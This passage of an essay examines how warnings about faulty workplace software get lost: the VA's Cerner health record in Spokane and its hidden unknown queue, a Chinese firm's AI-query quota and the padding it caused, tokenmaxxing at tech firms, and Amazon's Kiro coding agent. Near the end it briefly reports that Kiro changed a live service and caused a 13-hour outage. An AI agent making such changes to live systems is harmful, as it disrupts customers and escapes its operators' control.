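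Participants in these experiments risk nothing by speaking up, so the results are better evidence of what influences people than of how often real managers stay silent. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees about their workplaces, and 85% said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason, which 30% gave, was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. A quarter thought speaking up would be pointless. The sample is small and relies on memory, but the result suggests that silence is normal even in organizations where nothing has gone badly wrong.

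Phoenix fits this study less well than the others because many people did speak up. Pay advisers complained about their workload, and departments filled in their checklists honestly, even though the answers reflected badly on the project. Members of the project team may have spoken up less, but the auditors wrote little about that. An adviser who complained in 2015 and saw the files keep arriving would have had good reason to stop complaining.

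The auditors recommended that internal audit groups report to deputy ministers on such projects and that the Treasury Board Secretariat require independent reviews. But *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) argues that even aggressive auditors can't make up for project staff who withhold information. On Phoenix, though, an auditor would hardly have needed the project staff, because the departments had already written down what was wrong. The deputy minister could have learned a good deal in early February 2016 by asking a few departments for their checklists.

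## The US Veterans Affairs health record: 38,700 tickets and a hidden queue

Canada's pay advisers and departments had to get their warnings past three executives. Hospital staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could report faults in their new health record directly to its supplier. They filed tens of thousands of reports in the first five months, but many staff then gave up reporting.

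VA runs the largest integrated health system in the United States. Its hospitals kept their records in VistA, software that VA had been developing since the 1980s. In 2018 VA signed a $10 billion contract to replace VistA with a commercial system from Cerner, which had also supplied the ordering systems in Pittsburgh, Seattle and Stanford. The Department of Defense was already installing the same product, and VA wanted both departments to use a common record.

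The first hospital to switch was the Mann-Grandstaff VA Medical Center in Spokane, Washington, a small hospital that had served about 35,000 patients the previous year. VA postponed a launch planned for March 2020 because the system was only "75-80 percent" ready, and the pandemic delayed it further. The system went live on 24 October 2020.

Complaints about prescriptions and missed care soon reached VA's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), which published three reports on Spokane in March 2022. One of them, VA OIG's *Ticket Process Concerns and Underlying Factors Contributing to Deficiencies* (2022), covers what happened to the fault reports that staff filed.

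### What happened to the tickets

Anyone in Spokane who found a fault could phone Cerner's service desk or fill in a form on one of two websites. Each report created a ticket, a numbered record of the problem. Service desk staff then solved the problem or sent it to another team. Under the contract, a ticket was fully resolved only when VA confirmed the fix. In principle, the channel was well designed, because a nurse's description reached the supplier without a manager softening it.

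Users had filed more than 38,700 tickets by 31 March 2021, or about 240 a day. Many were probably minor, because staff used the same system to ask for help. Reports of dangerous faults therefore arrived among many routine requests, much as complaints about Phoenix joined an existing backlog.

The inspectors examined two groups of tickets related to complaints they had received. Of 221 tickets about medication, Cerner's staff had closed 77% and cancelled 9%. A third of the closed ones had no documented resolution. Of 210 tickets about coordinating care, the staff had closed 70% and cancelled 21%, and only 1% had been closed without a documented resolution. Because the inspectors chose tickets that matched complaints, these percentages may not hold for all 38,700.

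A note on a ticket doesn't prove that anyone fixed the fault. Somebody closed a ticket about incomplete patient instructions with the comment that there would be a meeting the following week, and nothing then ensured that the meeting would lead to a repair. Some cancellations were reasonable, such as those of duplicate tickets.

Part of the trouble was that the service desk couldn't see what the staff saw. Support staff usually diagnose a fault by trying to reproduce it on their own screens, but Cerner had built them a copy of the military's version of the record, not the version Spokane used. Support staff closed some tickets because they couldn't reproduce the fault, and one note left it to the client to get in touch if it happened again. Because they were looking at different software, their failure to reproduce a fault was weak evidence that it didn't exist. Faults will probably be even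 harder to reproduce with AI agents, because an agent may take different steps when someone repeats the same request.

Staff also heard little back about their tickets. When Richard Stone, then VA's acting under secretary for health, visited Spokane in January 2021, frontline staff told him that their tickets went into a "black hole". According to VA's review of the visit, after 90 days employees in every service had "given up" on tickets and were looking for workarounds. Some were considering leaving after decades at VA.

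Organizational silence developed here in about three months, among people who had reported a lot at first. They seem to have stopped because reporting was useless rather than because it was risky. A manager who watched only the number of new tickets could easily have taken the drop as a sign that the system was stabilizing.

Staff couldn't work around some of the faults. When VA moved its data into the new system, outdated military records overwrote patients' addresses and phone numbers. Staff corrected them by hand, but the system restored the old ones at midnight. VA sends about 80% of its outpatient prescriptions by mail, so a wrong address could keep a patient's drugs from arriving.

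By May 2021, staff were increasingly reporting problems with the record through VA's patient safety system instead. A patient safety manager reviews each report and judges how likely someone is to get hurt, and how badly. That is a more useful way to sort reports than by whether a support worker can reproduce the fault. A senior VA safety official who visited that month concluded that the record still posed risks to veterans.

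VA's leaders responded in March 2021 by announcing a review of the whole project and delaying the rollout to the next hospitals. The review, published in July, confirmed that the ticket process was deficient and proposed prioritizing tickets that affected safety. It also proposed measures of improvement, including the average number of days to resolve a ticket, the number of open tickets and the percentage closed. Cerner's staff could have improved all three figures by closing tickets without fixing the problems, which was the practice the hospital had been complaining about.

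### Incidents and change requests

VA and Cerner sorted every ticket into two classes. An "incident" was something that had stopped working or a disruption to people's work. A "change request" asked for an enhancement or a new configuration to improve the user's experience.

Anybody could report an incident, and the service desk was supposed to deal with it quickly. Only a supervisor or a "super-user", an employee with extra training, could submit a change request. Routine changes that VA had already approved in principle, such as updating the details of a drug, went to a VA specialist. Anything else needed approval from a committee at the hospital and then from further groups that included VA, the military and Cerner. VA OIG reprinted VA's confusing diagram of this process to show how complicated it was.

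The extra approval had a purpose, because the military used the same software and a change for Spokane could affect military clinics. But many faults fit the definitions of both a change request and an incident. One employee filed five tickets asking for an alert when the status of a patient's referral changed. If the new record had never had this alert, nothing had stopped working, so the tickets were change requests. They were also incidents, because the missing alert disrupted the work. Without it, a doctor might not learn that a referral had stalled, and the patient might not get the care.

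Cerner's staff closed or cancelled all five tickets. In February, they wrote on one that enhancements in July would solve the problem. The inspectors worried that the service desk hadn't recognized the danger of waiting more than four months without an interim solution.

The classification therefore determined who could report a fault, who had to approve the repair and how long it might take. One reason Cerner's staff gave for cancelling incident tickets was that the problem required a change request. The employee then had to find a supervisor or super-user willing to resubmit the problem, and by then some staff no longer thought this was worth the effort.

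A VA health leader analyzed 621 change requests from the first three and a half months and found that 23% had been open for more than 30 days. Cerner's service desk had cancelled almost a third. The leader called this "unacceptable" and evidence of "a broken process". Cerner later agreed to pass change requests to the hospital's committee instead of closing them.

This way of sorting tickets is least suitable just after go-live. Most faults in an old system are features that have stopped working, but the worst faults in a new system may be part of its design. A support desk can classify a design fault, such as Spokane's most dangerous one, as a request for an improvement because the feature never worked properly.

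### The unknown queue

When doctors in Spokane ordered a follow-up appointment in the new record, they chose the clinic's location from a drop-down list. The system could deliver the order only if Cerner had linked that type of order to that location, but the list included every location. If a doctor chose an unlinked one, the system accepted the signed order and displayed it as successful. It then put the order in a holding list called the unknown queue, and the clinic never received it.

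VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022) describes how hard it was to notice undelivered orders. The doctor got no alert and had no access to the queue, and the clinic didn't know the order existed. A VA leader compared the system to a post office that hides undeliverable mail behind a bush instead of returning it.

Patients were in the best position to notice lost orders, because they had been told to expect an appointment and never got a call. On 28 October 2020, four days after the system went live, a radiology technician filed the first ticket about the problem after patients asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. The next day, Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 other lost orders.

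So the ticket system worked well in this case at first, and staff re-entered the lost orders by hand. These orders dated from the move to the new record, when staff had to copy radiology orders from VistA, so people may have thought the loss was a one-time problem. But the drop-down list still included locations where orders would not be delivered, and doctors kept choosing them. By June 2021, the system had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders, including 8,531 for radiology and 2,512 for other services such as appointments, heart tests and referrals.

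Cerner could have warned VA. Its customers had been discussing problems with the unknown queue on an online help forum since at least 2014, and one of its leaders told the inspectors that every client had the queue. A Cerner vice president, whom the company presented as its expert on the queue, didn't know of any information about it that Cerner had given VA's project office before go-live. Cerner later produced documentation stating that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020, but that leader and the leader's supervisor both said they hadn't known about the queue before go-live.

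The repairs took much longer than the discovery:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | A technician reports lost orders, and Cerner finds over 2,000 |
| May 2021 | A VA patient safety team goes to Spokane; it lists 60 safety concerns and ranks the queue among the top three |
| June 2021 | VA begins checking whether the lost orders harmed patients |
| September 2021 | Cerner removes the unlinked locations from the list |
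| February 2022 | Cerner adds an alert for doctors who choose an unlinked location |
| March 2022 | VA staff can produce their own list of orders in the queue |

Doctors thus waited more than 15 months after the first ticket for an alert that VistA had always given them. In VistA, a doctor who entered an invalid order saw a warning and couldn't sign the order. Until March 2022, hospital staff also depended on a Cerner employee to send them a daily list of stuck orders, which the staff cancelled and re-entered one at a time.

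VA's reviewers examined 1,286 of the lost orders and found 149 cases of harm: 2 major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. VA's definition of minor harm covers cases with no injury and no extra care, so most of the 149 were delays that did no lasting damage. One diabetic patient waited 14 months for an appointment about treatment. VA classed this as minor, although the inspectors noted that the patient had been newly diagnosed with kidney disease due to diabetes by the next primary care visit.

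One of the two major cases involved a homeless veteran in his sixties with depression. His psychiatrist ordered another appointment in four weeks. The order went to the unknown queue, and nobody scheduled the appointment. Six weeks after the first visit, he called a crisis line from a park, said he planned to kill himself with a razor, and was admitted to a psychiatric ward. We can't know whether the appointment would have prevented this.

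The count of 149 harmed patients covers only about one in nine of the undelivered orders. The true number may well be higher, but multiplying 149 by nine would be wrong, because most of the other orders were probably radiology requests, which some radiology staff could find in a separate "virtual room" after a technician discovered it.

### 28 orders or 522

In late 2021, VA's leaders had detailed information about the harm. For a congressional hearing on 2 November, VA's health staff prepared a document for Donald Remy, the deputy secretary. It listed 2 major, 21 moderate and 185 mild harms in Spokane related to the new record. Remy's testimony didn't mention harm to patients.

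Later that month, on a virtual visit to Spokane, Remy saw a presentation about the homeless veteran's case. He also received a statement in which a VA physician called the queue "inexcusable and indefensible". On 27 December he forwarded this material to the executive director of the office in charge of the new record. In April 2022, the executive director told Congress that there wasn't "any evidence that it has harmed any patients".

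Canada's deputy minister never received Gartner's warning about Phoenix, but these two leaders had the evidence in their inboxes. Their case therefore looks more like the deaf effect than the mum effect. They may have thought the harm was too uncertain to mention. Remy later wrote that the queue had "potentially resulted in harm", although VA's own reviewers had classified each case.

On 23 June 2022, VA's leaders met the inspectors to discuss their draft report. The executive director said that work on the unknown queue was complete and that the queue contained 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had checked it that morning and found 522.

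Both figures may have been correct. In his written reply, Remy gave 28 as Cerner's average for Spokane alone in May, while the inspectors had counted orders at six medical centers. He added that Spokane had 5 orders in the queue on the day of the meeting. If so, the other five centers had about 517. Five weeks earlier, the inspectors had found 206 orders across VA's sites. Spokane's staff had spent 20 months learning to empty the queue, so their average was a poor guide to hospitals that had started using the record that spring.

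VA's leaders relied on the supplier's summary of the hospital with the most practice, while the inspectors ran a report in the live system. Anyone in the executive director's office could presumably have done the same, because VA had been able to produce these lists since March.

### "Human error"

Remy accepted both of the inspectors' recommendations but objected to much of their report. He wrote, "The primary reason an order may go unfulfilled is human error", and gave data entry mistakes as an example.

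This user-error explanation is narrowly true, because each of these orders got lost after a doctor chose the wrong location. But the system had offered that location, accepted it and indicated that the order had gone through. The inspectors found that the evidence didn't support Remy's explanation. They were troubled that he seemed to excuse Cerner for not telling VA about the queue and blame the staff for the results.

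One way to test a user-error explanation, such as Amazon's for one of its own outages, is to ask whether other competent people would have made the same mistake. In Spokane, 273 clinicians entered the 1,286 orders that VA reviewed. Retraining might have made sense if two or three people had been responsible, but when hundreds make the same error on one screen, the screen's design is probably the cause. VA's repairs also suggest a design problem, since VA changed the software by removing the unlinked locations and adding an alert.

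Remy's other arguments were stronger. He said the queue was a deliberate safety net for orders that the system couldn't deliver, and that the region's hospital leaders wanted to keep it now that they knew how to use it. The average number of orders in Spokane's queue had fallen from 1,221 in December 2020 to 28 in May 2022. The inspectors agreed that the queue worked as Cerner had designed it, but said the design was unsafe. They also said VA could do more to reduce the danger without abolishing the queue.

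Remy also called the original backlog "a shared failure of process, not technology", because staff hadn't dealt with the queue for six weeks and Cerner hadn't reminded VA to check it. The criticism of staff is hard to accept, because they didn't know the queue existed and couldn't open it. Remy also thought the radiology orders shouldn't count as unfilled because they came from walk-in patients. The inspectors kept them in the total because radiology staff still had to deal with each one.

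VA OIG had recommended that VA review why Cerner, the supplier, hadn't told it about the queue, but closed that recommendation in September 2022 as "not implemented". In February 2023 it closed its other recommendation, to evaluate the queue and the repairs, as implemented.

The UK Post Office's Horizon system is an extreme case of users taking the blame for software. From about 2000, the Post Office required the subpostmasters who ran its branches to keep their accounts on Horizon. Faults in the software made money appear to be missing, and the Post Office held subpostmasters responsible for the shortfalls. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else had the problem. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting, using Horizon's figures as evidence, and some went to prison. The scale of the problem became clear only after 555 claimants sued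 as a group. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused discrepancies in branch accounts, and in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions by law. VA's clinicians risked nothing comparable, but in both cases each person saw only their own failed transaction, and the organization that could have compared them began by assuming the software was right.

### The same complaints at other hospitals

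VA had introduced the record at five sites by mid-2022. It then paused for a year over safety and functionality and halted the rollout in 2023, according to Military Times' *After three-year hiatus, VA to resume rollout of new electronic medical records* (2026). A sixth site, which VA shares with the military, went live in March 2024.

According to MDedge's *VA restarts EHR rollout after addressing issues*, an investigation by *The Spokesman-Review* and *The Washington Post* found that the record had "played a role" in more than 4,400 cases of harm and six deaths. The number of harm cases is about 30 times the inspectors' 149, but the newspapers counted harm from the whole system, while the 149 cases came from the unknown queue alone. Playing a role is also a looser standard than causing harm.

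In 2024 the inspectors visited two of the later sites, in southern Oregon and Walla Walla, Washington. VA OIG's *Facility Leaders and Staff Have Concerns about VA’s New Electronic Health Record* (2024) lists familiar complaints, including help desk tickets closed without resolution. Staff in Oregon had submitted hundreds of tickets about the program for homeless veterans, where the record lacked alerts for matters that needed attention. In Walla Walla, an employee who tracked the figures said appointments that used to take 30 minutes now took almost an hour.

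Oregon's staff had also developed a workaround much like PubOrg's extra purchase order lines. The system wouldn't close certain appointments about toxic exposure without a billable charge, but VA can't bill for them. Staff recategorized them as "between visit encounters", which didn't need a charge, so any later count of these appointments would probably be too low.

The inspectors returned to Spokane in November 2024, four years after go-live. Staff told them about 4,000 change requests were still waiting with Oracle, the software company that had bought Cerner in 2022. Primary care staff said some tasks took three to four times as long as they had in VistA, according to VA OIG's *Healthcare Facility Inspection of the VA Spokane Healthcare System in Washington* (2025). The record didn't track referrals to doctors outside VA, so staff kept their own tallies and checked each referral individually.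 It also didn't alert doctors when test results arrived from outside laboratories, so they had to remember to look.

These are mostly the staff's own estimates, and people tend to remember an old system fondly. But departing doctors also named the health record as a reason for leaving, and they had little to gain by exaggerating.

In a questionnaire, staff in Spokane told the inspectors that they felt comfortable raising safety concerns and difficult issues with their leaders. Those leaders agreed with them about the health record, had entered tickets themselves and had taken the matter to VA's national health leaders. Employers often respond to silence by encouraging people to speak up, but Spokane's staff were already doing so. The obstacle lay with the people who had to approve and make the changes. The inspectors made no new recommendation on the record because one from March 2022 was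 still open. It had asked VA to make sure that its rollout schedule reflected the resolution of Spokane's problems.

### Thirteen hospitals in 2026

VA resumed the rollout in April 2026 at four medical centers in Michigan. *The RoundUP*, VA's newsletter on the project, reported more than 10,000 new users there and called the launch VA's largest simultaneous launch of the record. Four centers in Ohio and Kentucky followed in June (Olsen, 2026, *VA deploys Oracle EHR to 4 medical centers in Ohio, Kentucky*), and three in Indiana went live in August (Hughes, 2026, *VA deploys Oracle EHR to 3 medical centers in Indiana*).

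By November, VA had completed all 13 launches it had planned for the year, and it plans 26 more in 2027. GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, testimony to the Senate that month, notes that the 13 launches took six months, while the original six sites took more than three years. VA sped up partly by standardizing its processes. Standardization may also help with tickets, because a fault that appears in the same form at 13 hospitals is easier to recognize than 13 different local faults. But it also means an undiscovered fault will reach many more patients before anyone finds it.

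The system has become more reliable in some respects since its early years, when staff suffered many interruptions. At a December 2025 hearing covered by Healthcare Dive, VA and Oracle leaders said there had been no systemwide outages in 10 months of the 2025 fiscal year. Staff notice an outage immediately, but the unknown queue lost 11,000 orders while the system was running normally, so outage figures would not have revealed the problem.

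VA has also made progress on GAO's 18 recommendations. It had not fully implemented 16 of them at the time of that hearing, and GAO put the number at 11 in November 2026. One, from 2023, was to resolve trouble tickets within set time limits, and ExecutiveGov lists it as partially implemented. Time limits would help the employee who waited months for a referral alert. They could also encourage support staff to close tickets early, unless the person who reported the fault has to confirm the fix. The original contract required this confirmation, but Cerner's staff closed tickets without it.

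The cost has risen along with the pace. Oliverio (2026) reported in *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B* that VA now estimates the whole project at $56.5 billion, and that federal auditors were still waiting for records showing how VA reached that figure.

VA officials told GAO that the four Michigan centers were generally meeting their performance targets, and took this as a sign that the centers could serve veterans about as well as before. If so, Michigan's start was much better than Spokane's. It is less clear whether the staff agree, because VA had not finished its user satisfaction survey.

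## A medical-device company's monthly quota of AI queries

Staff at VA hospitals had to use the new health record because it had replaced the old one. Employers can seldom enforce the use of an AI assistant this way, so some set a quota instead. Quotas invite gaming, which means raising a measured number without doing what it is supposed to represent. Newspapers have reported many examples, but these can't establish how common gaming is. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) could estimate this at one Chinese company because the researchers had the full text of every query its employees sent.

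The company, called MedTech Corp in the paper, employs about 9,000 people. On 1 March 2025 it opened an internal AI chatbot to everyone outside production. MedTech had built the chatbot on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, and adapted it to its own technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could use it to put together a customer profile and a sales pitch in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes of searching by hand. Yet by the end of March only 14.8% of employees had tried it.

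On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all of these roughly 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month, or roughly ten per working day. Employees got a formal warning the first time they missed the target and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they kept missing it. *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026), an earlier account of the same company, adds that the first warning went only to employees who sent fewer than 180 queries.

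The mandate got many people to try the assistant. By the end of April, 46% of employees had used it at least once, and by the end of June, 59% had. The quota began everywhere on the same day, so there is no comparison group, but nothing else seems likely to have tripled the number of users in a month. Even so, after three months about four in ten employees had never sent a query. Presumably many of them accepted the penalties or worked in branches that didn't impose any.

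The people who did use the assistant mostly stopped when they reached the quota. In 12% of cases an employee sent exactly 200 queries in a month, and in 95% they sent no more than 220. If people had asked only when they needed an answer, some would have sent 90 queries and others 350. They also sent queries faster at the end of the month. Each of the last few days accounted for 7% to 8% of the month's queries, compared with about 3% for each working day in the first half.

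### Sorting the queries

Gong and colleagues counted a query as repeated if it exactly matched one the same person had already sent that month. They also used a language model to classify each query as clearly related to work, weakly related or off-task. They gave the model the employee's position and department but not the date or the target in force. As a check, three people labelled 1,000 random queries by hand, and the model's labels closely matched the majority's (Cohen's kappa was 0.815, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

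Under the 200-query quota, 31% of queries were repeated or off-task. The off-task queries included a request for a groom's wedding speech and a question about whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3 in fish.

The true share of padding was probably higher than 31%. A query with one word changed did not count as repeated. The model also treated a single term from the employee's field as clearly work-related, so a salesperson who typed a product name and ignored the answer would have added to the useful total. The estimate also has errors in the other direction, since people sometimes repeat a question to get a better answer. But repetition was concentrated near the monthly deadline, and it fell when the company lowered the target, although the assistant had not changed.

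### A lower target in some branches

In July 2025 MedTech's headquarters lowered the monthly target from 200 queries to 100. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched that month and eight more by December. The other 15 were still enforcing the old target at the end of the year.

Because the rollout was uneven, Gong and colleagues could estimate the lower target's effect by comparing branches. As an invented example, suppose average use falls by 35 queries in a branch that has switched, and by 6 over the same months in a branch that hasn't. The drop of 6 presumably comes from things that affected the whole company, such as holidays, so the lower target accounts for the other 29. The study applies the same logic to all 42 branches over ten months.

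The method assumes that the branches would have followed similar trends if none had switched. Before July, employees averaged 88 queries a month in the branches that later switched and 67 in those that didn't. That gap could be chance, and the method allows for steady differences, but the two groups may have been less alike than randomly chosen groups would be. Their trends were similar before the switch, which gives the assumption some support.

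| Queries per employee per month | Change under the lower target | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 | −30% |
| Repeated or off-task | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 | −68% |
| Work-related and not repeated | −2.7 | −14.2 to 7.5 | −7% |

A branch of 100 people would make about 2,900 fewer queries a month. About 2,600 of those, or 90%, would be repeated or off-task queries. The best estimate of the loss in useful queries is about 270, and the true figure could easily be zero. A manager who saw only the total on a dashboard would probably report that the branch had lost 30% of its AI adoption.

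Work-related queries changed little on average because two groups of employees moved in opposite directions. Those who had stayed close to 200 queries a month sent about 20 fewer work-related queries a month under the lower target, while everyone else sent about 14 more. Either the first group gave up some real use, or many of their work-related queries had been padding that the model couldn't detect. Queries with the highest relevance score, which concerned a specific product and a specific customer or problem, rose by 11.5 per person.

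The estimates also depend somewhat on the method. When Gong and colleagues allowed each branch its own trend over time, the estimated fall in work-related queries grew to 8.7. Repeated or off-task queries still made up most of the total decline, but their share dropped from 90% to about 73%.

Sales figures were available for more than 500 salespeople in eight branches. Their monthly sales rose by 7% under the lower target, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 15%. This seems like a lot for the time saved, since the salespeople sent about 30 fewer queries a month, which would free up one hour at two minutes each. Gong and colleagues also estimate how each salesperson's sales moved with their queries, and by that estimate, 28 fewer repeated or off-task queries would go with only about 0.7% more sales. The rest of the increase might come from timing, if salespeople had been spending the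 last days of the month on queries instead of closing deals. It is safer to conclude that the lower target didn't hurt sales than that it raised them by 7%.

### Who knew about the padding

The employees noticed the problem first because they were retyping the same question. They complained that 200 queries were hard to think up and took too long. The branches passed the complaints to headquarters, which acted within three months. That was fast compared with the 15 months that VA's doctors waited for an alert about lost orders.

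The complaint was accurate, but Gong and colleagues don't describe any branch mentioning the padding. An employee who mentioned it would have been admitting to it. Branch managers were probably padding too, so they had a similar reason not to mention it. When the target fell, managers cut about 32 repeated or off-task queries a month, compared with about 25 for other staff. People who had tried the assistant before it was compulsory cut about 38, so padding wasn't limited to those who disliked the tool.

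Headquarters had every query on its own platform and was already using the logs to find people who missed the quota, but it lowered the target without reading the queries or reviewing usage. The decision was good, but headquarters knew only that the quota was a burden, not that nearly a third of the use it had produced was waste. As at Alpha, the consulting firm that bought Lotus Notes, only outside researchers found out what people were doing with the software.

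The 15 branches that kept the old target show that a decision by headquarters can also fail to reach employees. The chief executive's office had announced the quota in a formal notice but sent the reduction as a memo, which some branches treated as a guideline while they waited for confirmation. Their employees couldn't learn of the change from the assistant, because it displayed each person's running total but not the target. In December they were still padding their query counts to meet a target that headquarters had judged too demanding in July.

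The study by Gong and colleagues doesn't show whether the quota hid faults in the assistant. They couldn't see whether anyone used the answers, and they didn't measure errors or safety, which matter a great deal at a company that makes heart valves and similar devices. The study also covers only one company and a chatbot. Employees who make up tasks to meet a quota could do more harm with an agent, which could change real files, than with a chatbot, where a made-up question wastes a few minutes.

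### Tokenmaxxing

Technology companies often count tokens instead of queries. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes, each about four characters long by OpenAI's estimate. People in the industry call deliberately running up token counts "tokenmaxxing".

A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which ranked the top 250 token users among more than 85,000 staff and gave them titles such as "Token Legend", Fortune (2026) reported in April. Total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026). That is about 700 million tokens per employee, far more than anyone could read in a month, so agents must have processed most of them without a person looking at the text. Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their numbers, The Decoder reported. MedTech's staff had to spend their own time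 padding their query counts, which limited how much they padded.

Amazon employees did something similar, running an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard. Amazon had told them that token counts wouldn't affect their reviews, but several said they worried that managers were watching anyway. A usage count can become a target even without a formal penalty if staff don't believe the company's assurances.

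Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the token use at either company was padding, because they haven't read the logs. Heavy use can also be worthwhile. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive as a result. Bosworth was defending his own company's policy, but a few engineers like this would make the leaderboard a poor guide to who was wasting money.

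### Employers that changed course

Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, announced in April 2025 that it would assess employees on their AI use. About a year later its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, said the company had dropped the idea. *‘I’m not going to force you’* (Munis, 2026) recounts that employees had asked whether the company wanted them to use AI for its own sake, and that von Ahn came to agree that in some cases AI "did not fit" the work. This is a rare example of staff objections reaching someone who could act on them. The public had also reacted badly to the announcement, with some users deleting the app, so we can't tell how much the employees' questions influenced the decision.

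Meta told its engineers in September 2026 that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact" (Cornelißen, 2026, *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*). The company called this a clarification of its existing policy, but some employees saw it as a change. According to the memo, 93% of code changes were made with the help of AI agents (龙, *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*). When nearly everyone uses a tool, managers can no longer distinguish good work from bad by counting users. Around the same time, Meta was encouraging staff to try its own new agent (Pearl, 2026, *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*).

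Amazon shut down its leaderboard and then revised its guidelines for software engineers in October, according to Tilo's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026). Tech Times' *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026) reports that the company now tells engineers to judge AI by its effect on customers and the business, and warns them that heavy use can raise costs without improving results.

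Accenture's position is more confused. Besides linking promotions to AI use, the firm was monitoring some senior staff's weekly log-ins to its AI tools, as Fortune (2026) reported in February. Within months, it was worried that people were using AI too much. 404 Media's *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* describes leaked audio of an internal meeting in which Accenture's agentic AI strategy lead said non-engineers were driving much of the firm's token use. Trivial tasks such as turning PDFs into slides were using up tokens. By October, Accenture was centrally funding only $29 a month of each employee's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and staff who needed more had to find the money in a project or team budget, according to Tech Times' *Accenture Workers Face $29 Claude AI Funding Cap* (2026).

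Accenture doesn't appear to have withdrawn the promotion rule. A senior manager there may therefore have a reason to log in every week but also a reason to use the tool as little as possible. The easiest way to do both would be to open it, ask a short question and close it.

Cost seems to have prompted many of these changes. Uber capped use after its chief technology officer said the company had used up its entire AI budget in four months. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta and AT&T have also set limits, and 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* reports that Microsoft has too. A large bill gets an executive's attention in a way that a complaint from a branch office may not, but an employer with a cheap chatbot may never get one. The bill also shows only how much AI the staff used, and a cap can cut useful work along with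 the padding.

### Better measures of use

Most usage dashboards would not have shown the padding at MedTech. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot dashboard counts people as active if they have deliberately used the assistant at least once in the past 28 days. A single question in that period would be enough, even if it had nothing to do with work.

Microsoft also has a stricter category, the habitual user, who has used Copilot in at least nine of the past twelve weeks. A MedTech employee who rushed through 200 queries in the last week of each month would have used it in only about three weeks out of twelve, and so would not have qualified. The measure would stop working once an employer made habitual use the target, because employees could then meet it with one query a week.

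Young, a consultant, proposes using system logs to track a group of employees through five stages of changing how they work, from noticing the tool and trying to use it to making it a settled part of the job. Young cites monitoring data in which 82% of AI users kept using it from one quarter to the next, but only about 2% made it a consistent part of their work. Employers would see results only for groups. Young argues that individual scores would amount to surveillance and make people less honest in how they use the tools, which fits what happened at MedTech. Young has so far tested the method only on simulated employees and says the thresholds between stages still need checking against real ones.

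Others would leave AI use out of performance reviews. Dustin Snyder, a workforce consultant, told SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, that companies should give people an outcome and let them choose how to reach it. The marketing software company Omnisend takes an approach between the two. It offers raises of 2% to 4% to outstanding AI users, whom it judges on the time and money they save, the results of their AI workflows and how widely colleagues adopt those workflows. These measures are harder to fake than a query count, although employees who want the raise may have to estimate the time saved themselves.

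Judging employees by outcomes removes their reason to pad query counts, but it doesn't reveal the AI tool's faults. An employee who finds that the tool makes mistakes can go back to doing the task by hand, get a good review and never report the problem.

MedTech could easily have discovered the padding by having someone read a random sample of queries with the names removed. A sample of 1,000 would have been enough to estimate the share of repeated or off-task queries to within about three percentage points, as long as the reader could check each query against the same person's earlier ones. Staff might ask fewer honest questions if they knew someone was reading them, so the company would have to explain what the sample was for. It would also need readers who knew the subject if it wanted to check whether the assistant's answers were right.

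## Amazon's coding agent: an adoption target, staff objections and outages

Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, can change live systems, whereas MedTech's chatbot could only answer questions. Amazon recommended Kiro to engineers in November 2025 while tracking how many of them used AI. In December, engineers let Kiro change a live service, and customers in one region couldn't use the service for 13 hours. Amazon attributes the outage to user error.

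Much of what outsiders know about the case comes from anonymous employees and leaked documents. Amazon has confirmed some of it, disputed some and not responded to the rest.

### A recommended tool and a weekly target

Amazon released Kiro in July 2025. A developer describes a program in plain English and Kiro writes the code. If it has permission, it can also take actions such as altering or deleting part of a live system.

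Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) describes an internal memo that made Kiro "our recommended AI-native development tool". Two senior vice presidents signed it: Peter DeSantis of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, and Dave Treadwell, who oversees the technology behind the retail site. They wrote that Amazon would keep supporting the tools its engineers already used but did not plan to add more from other companies. Amazon confirmed the memo.

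DeSantis and Treadwell also asked engineers for feedback. But Amazon had made Kiro available worldwide a week earlier and was selling it to outside customers, so its managers had a commercial reason to play down Kiro's faults as well as to fix them.

The adoption target is less certain than the memo. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites employees who said Amazon wanted 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was closely tracking adoption. Bansal (2026) describes a looser target in *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, a *Guardian* investigation in which an Amazon engineer said that every team treated the figures differently and that some managers aimed to have at least 80% of their team using AI tools weekly. The *Guardian* saw a dashboard that showed teams their adoption and depth of use, which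 another engineer said a senior colleague checked every day.

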